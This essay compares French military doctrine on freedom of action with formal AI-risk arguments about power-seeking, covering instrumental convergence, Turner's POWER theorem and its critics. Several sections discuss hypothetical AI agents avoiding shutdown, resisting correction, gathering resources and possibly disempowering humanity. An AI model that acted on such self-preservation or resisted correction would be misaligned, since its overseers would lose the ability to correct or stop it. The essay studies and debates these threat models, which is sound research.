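A limited version of the currency claim holds. Within a single conflict, one can compare two positions by the result a side can expect from each after the enemy makes the reply that is best for himself. By this test, position B ranks above position A if the enemy can block one route, and the driver without a wheel ranks above the driver who still has one. The test also fits the case of Bitche, where a guarded road was worth more to the Fifth Corps than a choice of unguarded ones. Planners can use it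 to choose between two dispositions of the same army, because the aim and the enemy are the same for both.

Freedom of action is much less useful for comparing an army with a guerrilla movement, and a common currency would have to allow that comparison. In Algeria by 1960, the French army could hold the cities and the FLN could keep the war going, whatever the other side did. These abilities have no common unit, so we can't subtract one from the other to find out who was ahead. We can ask whether each was enough for the side that had it. Holding the cities did not give France a settlement it could live with, while keeping the war going was enough for the FLN as long as the French were likely to tire first. Deciding whether each side had enough therefore requires a judgement about French politics, which measuring their options would not have supplied.

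The claim is most plausible in peacetime, when a government does not yet know whom it will face or over what. It can then use Kreps's method to value a new capability by how likely it is to be the best one available, and by how much better it would be than the next best. For France in 1936, a small force ready to march at once would have rated highly on both measures, provided the government was willing to use it. One more reserve division for the continuous front would have made the army larger but added almost nothing to France's freedom of action.

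## Is this the same idea as option-based power in arguments about AI risk?

Some researchers who worry about advanced AI define power by what an agent can still bring about, which sounds much like freedom of action. They use the idea to predict how machines will behave and, unlike Foch and Beaufre, have defined it mathematically.

### Why almost any goal favours open options

The argument about AI risk is usually called instrumental convergence. It is the claim that AI agents, systems that act in the world to achieve goals, would pursue some of the same means even if their final goals were very different. A very capable agent's goal might be to prove theorems, make paperclips or fetch coffee. Whatever its goal, it will probably fail if someone switches it off, and money, electricity and computing power would help it with nearly any of these goals. It therefore has a reason to avoid shutdown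 and gather resources even if it doesn't value either for its own sake. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made this case in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed it in 2012.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, treats most of these means as forms of power. An agent that survives can still affect the world, and one with more money or information can affect it in more ways. He adds that the argument needs two more premises to show any danger. The first is that it is hard to be confident, before anyone uses a system, that training has removed its tendencies to seek power. The second is that a power-seeking system with superhuman abilities would threaten humanity.

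### How Turner and colleagues measure power

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, wanted to find out whether this reasoning holds mathematically or whether people are just projecting human ambition onto machines. They model the world as a finite set of states, with fixed rules for how each action leads from one state to others. A reward function gives every state a number and represents the agent's goal. An optimal policy is a rule of behaviour that collects as much reward over time as possible. They define the power of being in state s, which they write in capitals, as

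POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

R(s) is the reward for being in s. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, is the value of a reward one step later as a fraction of its value now. V* is the total discounted reward an optimal policy would collect from s onwards, and E is the average over many possible reward functions. Turner and colleagues subtract R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't change that. The fraction at the front turns the total into an average per step, since a reward of 1 at every future step adds up to γ/(1 − γ).

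POWER is what an agent could expect to gain from a position if it learned its goal only on arriving there and then acted perfectly. For a single choice, this is the value Kreps gave to a set of options, except that possible goals take the place of possible future situations.

In the simplest case, the agent picks one of n end states and stays there, and each has an independent random value spread evenly between 0 and 1. The chance that all n are worth less than x is xⁿ, so the expected value of the best one is

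1 − ∫₀¹ xⁿ dx = n/(n + 1)

One end state gives 1/2, two give 2/3 and three give 3/4. The gains shrink quickly, from 1/12 for the third end state to 1/110 for the tenth.

An older measure, empowerment, is the greatest amount of information an agent's actions can carry about what it will observe a chosen number of steps later. In a world without chance, where the agent can reach n distinguishable states in that many steps, empowerment is log₂ n bits.

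| End states within reach | Expected value of the best | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 2 |
| 8 | 0.89 | 3 |
| 16 | 0.94 | 4 |

Empowerment counts options, so it has the weaknesses of counting. Turner and colleagues add two objections. Someone has to choose how many steps to look ahead, and in one of their examples the answer depends on whether that number is odd or even. Empowerment can also give two positions the same score even though only one lets the agent choose its route independently of its destination.

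On these assumptions, each added option is worth less than the last, so an agent has a much stronger reason to avoid shutdown than to take over everything it can. An agent with nine end states can expect 0.9. Shutdown, which leaves it with one, would reduce that by 0.4, whereas a tenth end state would add less than 0.01. But the conclusion depends heavily on the assumptions. If each outcome instead had one chance in a thousand of being worth 1 and were otherwise worthless, having a hundred outcomes to choose from would be about 95 times as good as having one, and an agent with goals like that would go on wanting more options for much longer.

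### What does the theorem prove?

Suppose an agent must go left or right and can't come back. Left leads to end state A, while right offers a choice between B and C. There are six ways to distribute rewards of 1, 2 and 3 among the three states, and going left is best only in the two where A gets the reward of 3.

A short proof shows that this is no accident. If a distribution of rewards makes left best, swapping the rewards of A and B makes right best. Each distribution that favours left therefore has a matching one that favours right, so left can never be best under more than half of the distributions.

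Turner and colleagues prove a general version for cases where one position contains a copy of another, meaning that, after some pairs of states are swapped, everything the agent could do from the smaller position it could also do from the larger one. The larger position then has at least as much POWER for "most" reward functions. Here "most" means that if the rewards of any reward function are shuffled among the states in every possible way, at least as many shuffles favour the larger position as favour the smaller. If the agent also has to choose permanently between the two positions, moving to the larger one tends to be optimal in the same sense.

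Exact copies are hard to find in a complicated environment, so "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" proves a more widely applicable result for agents that care only about their average reward in the very long run. For these agents, only the states or cycles where they end up matter. Shutdown is normally a state that leads nowhere else. If it is one of 1,000 end states with different rewards, it is the best of them in only one of every 1,000 ways of shuffling those rewards. The paper's example is the video game Pac-Man, in a position where a player who turns left will meet a ghost and die, but one who turns the other way can still reach thousands of end states. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though few of them resemble the game's real scoring.

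The theorem covers perfect policies in finite worlds. Even there, the move that leads to more POWER isn't always the best one. In an example from the paper's appendix, going north leads to a position with POWER of 3/4, and going north-east leads to one with 2/3. Yet north-east is the better move with probability 2/3, because for most goals the position with more POWER is a detour.

A perfect policy also assumes perfect knowledge. By the basic definition, anyone filling in a lottery ticket has the power to win, since some choice of numbers would win. Turner and colleagues therefore suggest a variant that uses the best policy the agent knows about. This variant better describes de Failly's position in August 1870, when all his roads to Bitche were open but he did not know it.

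### Do random goals lead to a search for power?

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia with random desires. In a one-off decision, she is equally likely to prefer either of any two options. Instrumental convergence could still hold, because this result only compares options two at a time. If 99 out of 100 plans begin with the same step, Sia will probably take that step.

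Gallow finds such a bias when decisions come in sequence. Suppose Sia sees a different prize each day and can either take it, which ends the game, or wait for the next. If there are 100 prizes and she is equally likely to want any of them most, the probability that she takes the first is 1 in 100. So random desires favour acts that leave more choices for later. They also favour acts that leave less to chance and, in many simple decisions, acts that keep her present desires intact. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) disputes the usual emphasis on preserving goals, arguing that an agent can be perfectly rational about means without doing so.

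Gallow denies that preferring to have later choices amounts to preferring survival. He imagines that Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with one chance in six of dying. If she lives, she faces the same choice again. Roulette leads to more possible choices, so if Sia's desires are random, she is more likely to choose it. He also doubts that a world without people would offer Sia more choices, since other agents force many decisions on us. And an act can be more likely than the alternatives but still unlikely. Someone asked for a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will probably say neither.

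The roulette case is rather artificial, because in most real decisions the dangerous course also leaves an agent with fewer choices. But it does show that one can't infer survival from open options without knowing something about the decision. In a later exchange with critics, Gallow pointed out that the biases he describes can also conflict, because a plan with more choices usually leaves more to chance. He could not say which bias would be stronger in the case a critic had raised.

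Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, replies that the argument doesn't depend on random desires. If a goal takes time to achieve, an agent that stops early does worse by that goal, however common such goals are. This is hard to dispute for an agent that already has such a goal. But it gives only the direction of the incentive, not its size, and Clark concedes that direction alone doesn't yield a prediction.

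Tarsney supports the argument up to a point. He defines power as the ability to influence how likely various outcomes are. If an agent with random goals could do everything from one position that it could from another, and more, it is more likely to choose the position with more options, and may give something up or take a risk to get there. But real choices nearly always open some possibilities and close others.

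For those cases Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what an agent with unknown goals will probably choose. His proof works for any number of outcomes above two, but an example with four shows the idea. In position X, the agent can rule out any one outcome and leave the other three equally likely. In position Y, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2 and leave the others at 1/6 each. An agent that is happy with three of the outcomes and hates the fourth is certain to get what it wants in X, but has only a 5/6 chance in Y. An agent that wants only one outcome has a 1/3 chance of getting it in X and a 1/2 chance in Y.

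This situation is common in strategy. A state that mainly wants to avoid being conquered resembles the agent that prefers X, and a state that wants one particular province resembles the agent that prefers Y. Beaufre started from the fact that opponents want different things, and Tarsney's proof suggests that any measure of their power has to take those differences into account.

Tarsney thinks the incompleteness matters less for an agent that could gain almost absolute power, because being able to bring about nearly any outcome is attractive whatever the agent wants. If future AI agents instead face many strong rivals, and pursuing power is risky and takes a lot of resources, he expects instrumental convergence to be of relatively little use in predicting what they will do.

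### What do the theorems say about trained systems?

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that writers on AI risk move too easily from the claim that power is useful to the claim that agents will pursue it, and then to the claim that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

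He thinks the theorems support, at most, a prediction that agents would resist shutdown. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents would also accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment". They say they don't yet understand when or why an agent seeking POWER would disempower others.

Thorstad also tries to use the theorem against the argument it is meant to support. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with what he calls Dreamland, a huge network of harmless states where an agent can do things like count sheep but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything else available to the agent, so by the theorem most agents should go there. Either this would make agents safe, in which case the danger is easy to remove, or a sensible agent would see that the states in Dreamland are much alike and not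 count them separately. In the second case, little follows from shutdown being a single state.

A defender could reasonably say that the theorem takes the list of states as given, and that whoever applies it should list only differences that matter. That person must then judge which differences matter, just as someone had to judge which roads were worth counting.

Thorstad's most important objection for real systems is that shuffling an agent's rewards among outcomes is relevant only if training could easily have produced the shuffled values. An agent that values shutdown most will shut down, even if it would not after most shuffles, because it acts on the values it has. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100. He could also blackmail or murder her, and each extra crime increases the number of shuffles that would make him a criminal, but it hardly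 makes him more likely to be one. He expects something similar of a capable system trained on reasonably good data.

Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, offers a partial answer. He extends the results from perfect agents to any retargetable decision procedure, meaning one that aims at something else when its settings change. He notes that useful training methods are often retargetable. That seems right, since developers use the same methods to train systems for very different tasks. But being able to aim a training method at many targets doesn't make them all equally likely. Turner and colleagues had already acknowledged that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, and added that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

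A 2023 argument by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar is closer to how AI systems are trained in practice. As Clark describes it, they assume that an agent learns one of the goals compatible with its training, and argue that it would then be likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. Clark stresses that their result is analytical, not experimental. Although he defends a version of the AI argument, he considers it an open question whether the leading trained systems represent shutdown as undesirable. So he and Thorstad largely agree that the theorems describe tendencies across a space of possible goals and do not show which of those goals training produces.

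Thorstad's evidence that training produces good ones is weaker. He asked GPT-4o, an older language model, whether it would infect everyone with tumours in order to cure cancer faster, and it refused for sensible moral reasons. Turner's dissertation anticipates this kind of reassurance, arguing that an AI may know what people want and still not do it. A chat answer shows that a model can recognise the right course, but it is only weak evidence of how the model would act if it had a goal and the means to pursue it.

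### Power when there is an opponent

The original version of POWER has no opponent, whereas Beaufre's struggle for freedom of action requires one who reacts. In POWER, an enemy who blocks a road and a flood that washes it away are both represented as fixed rules about where actions lead.

*Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* (Jacob Stavrianos and Alexander Turner, posting as midco and TurnTrout, 2021) extends the measure to several players. A player's POWER is the average payoff he could expect across the goals he might have, if he made the best move for each goal while everyone else kept to their strategies. It is highest when the others all work for him and lowest when they all work against him.

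Their main result is that in games where the players' payoffs always add up to the same total, the players' POWER adds up to at least that total. It equals the total only when each player is already making the best reply to the others.

Suppose an attacker takes the north or the south road and a defender guards one of them. The attacker scores 1 if his road is unguarded, and otherwise the defender scores 1. If the attacker always goes north and the defender always guards the north, the attacker could score 1 by switching to the south, and the defender is already scoring 1, so each has POWER of 1 and the sum is 2. If the defender instead tosses a coin to choose which road to guard, the attacker can expect only 1/2 whatever he does, while the defender could still score 1 by guarding the north. If the attacker tosses a coin as well, each has POWER of 1/2 and the sum is 1.

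Each player reduced the other's POWER by becoming unpredictable, and left his own unchanged. Beaufre would have recognised this, and so would Admiral Labouérie, who wanted to make uncertainty a principle of war. The example also shows that one side's loss does not have to be the other's gain until both are playing well and their interests are completely opposed.

*Game theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility* places such games at one end of a scale and games in which all players want the same thing at the other. How scarce POWER is depends on where a game lies on that scale. Tarsney gives an example from the cooperative end. If several people are ordering a pizza and each is so meek that he would go along with anyone else's suggestion, then all of them have absolute power over the toppings. Most wars lie in the middle. Even the nuclear powers Beaufre wrote about shared an interest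 in not being destroyed.

The multi-player version of POWER can't explain the value of commitment. It holds everyone else's strategy fixed, so taking away one of a player's options can never raise his POWER. In a game of chicken, the driver who throws away his steering wheel gains only because the other driver changes course in response.

Game designers have come closest to building an artificial version of Beaufre's strategist. In a 2018 experiment by Christian Guckelsberger, Christoph Salge and Julian Togelius, which Turner and colleagues cite, trying to minimise a human player's empowerment, or range of options, was enough to make an artificial agent behave like an adversary. In other experiments, agents that tried to maximise a person's empowerment became helpful.

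Minimizing a player's empowerment need not produce intelligent hostility, though. Suppose a player can reach eight rooms, one of which contains the way out. Locking that room reduces his empowerment only from 3 bits to about 2.8, while locking six empty rooms reduces it to 1. Given the choice, an opponent who cared only about empowerment would lock the six empty rooms. Beaufre, who told strategists to look for the decisive point, would have locked the room with the way out.

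### One mission or every possible goal

Turner and colleagues draw on philosophy, economics and biology, but neither they nor Thorstad cite any strategists. The resemblance to French theory is worth examining, but it is not evidence that one tradition influenced the other.

The most obvious difference is that Foch's commander knows his goal. POWER averages over a range of goals, but de Failly had orders to go to Bitche, so the only question was how well his best plan would do. All his roads led to the same end state. If only the destination matters and the first road is certain to be open, a second road adds nothing to POWER. The second road mattered to Foch because an enemy might close the first.

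Bonaparte's position on the coast in 1796 is a better match for POWER, because he had not yet decided where to act and POWER measures this range of choice. A government in peacetime is a better match still.

Even then, a French planner would object to averaging over goals nobody has. In 1936, the ability to march on Madrid would have added to the French army's POWER if the average included reward functions that favoured being in Madrid, but it would not have helped France respond in the Rhineland. Giving realistic goals more weight, which the definition allows, can fix this, but it requires knowledge of the agent's aims, and the AI argument was supposed to work without that knowledge.

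### Advice and prediction

Foch told officers to protect their freedom of action because they so often failed to. According to the AI argument, sufficiently capable agents will keep their options open without being told to. De Failly's march therefore illustrates why Foch's principle is needed, but it is a difficult case for the view that agents with a goal will reliably seek the means to achieve it.

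Supporters of the AI argument can answer that de Failly was nothing like an optimal agent. In that case the theorem still holds, but the prediction depends on how closely real systems resemble the optimal agents that the theorem describes.

French theory also relies on a weaker premise than the argument about AI risk. Freedom of action only has to be useful to count as a principle of war, whether or not commanders want it or value it above other things. Gallow remarks that being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but that he isn't at all likely to try to become one, because he doesn't value the money more than the time it would take. Governments reason this way too. De Gaulle let Algeria go because he didn't think it was worth what France had to give up to hold it.

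Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a related point by comparing AI systems to states. A state may seek power without destroying all its competitors, perhaps because it gives some weight to the welfare of people elsewhere. An AI system might likewise want power, but not enough to wipe out humanity for it. The comparison is only mildly reassuring, because rivals who could hit back have also restrained states, and an AI system with almost absolute power would have no such rivals.

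In both traditions, though, options are only a means. An agent with high POWER that follows an optimal policy eventually settles into the end state or cycle of states that is best under its reward function, and gives up its other options. Foch similarly wanted an army to protect its freedom so that it could strike.

### Whom does the subordinate need to escape?

Foch wanted a subordinate to have freedom of action so that he could carry out his orders. The general marching to Montenotte protects his column against the Austrians, and if Bonaparte calls him back, he turns round. For an agent that values open options, an enemy roadblock and a recall order have the same effect, since each puts some end states out of reach. The definition of POWER does not distinguish an enemy from a superior. Turner concludes in his dissertation that because most possible goals conflict with human ones, a very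 intelligent agent "would very probably resist correction" once people had begun to use it.

Foch's safeguard was *discipline intellectuelle*, the subordinate's acceptance of his commander's purpose. The nearest equivalent in AI research is alignment, the attempt to give systems the aims their designers intend. Foch had advantages that AI designers lack. His officers were human beings with much the same education as their commanders, and the army had years to observe them before it gave them command of a corps.

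Even so, the safeguard could fail, because a subordinate who fully accepts the purpose may still disobey an order that he thinks will defeat it. When Foch disobeyed his orders at Morhange, he surely shared his commander's wish to beat the Germans. This suggests that a safe AI agent would need to accept correction as well as have the right goal.

Turner proposes to limit the subordinate's options directly. His method, attainable utility preservation, rewards an agent for completing its task but penalises it for changing its ability to complete a range of other tasks. The penalty discourages the agent both from breaking things it might need later and from gaining new abilities. Turner tested the method in small grid worlds and in more complex environments based on Conway's Game of Life, a mathematical game in which simple rules create elaborate patterns, and found that it made agents behave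 more cautiously. Foch would have thought this a strange instruction for an army, which is supposed to finish a campaign with more freedom than it had at the start. It would suit a flank guard better, because a detachment posted at a crossroads is not supposed to develop aims of its own.

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) goes further and proposes that AI agents should aim to increase human power. "Soft" maximisation means that an agent favours actions that score well without pushing the score as high as possible. The paper cautiously concludes that this might be safer than having agents pursue human welfare directly. Such an agent would have the job that Foch gave the brigade at Petit-Rederching, which used its strength so that others could carry out their plans. But the brigade served one corps with one destination, whereas an AI agent serving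 humanity would have to add together the power of people with different goals, and any way of doing that favours some of them over others.
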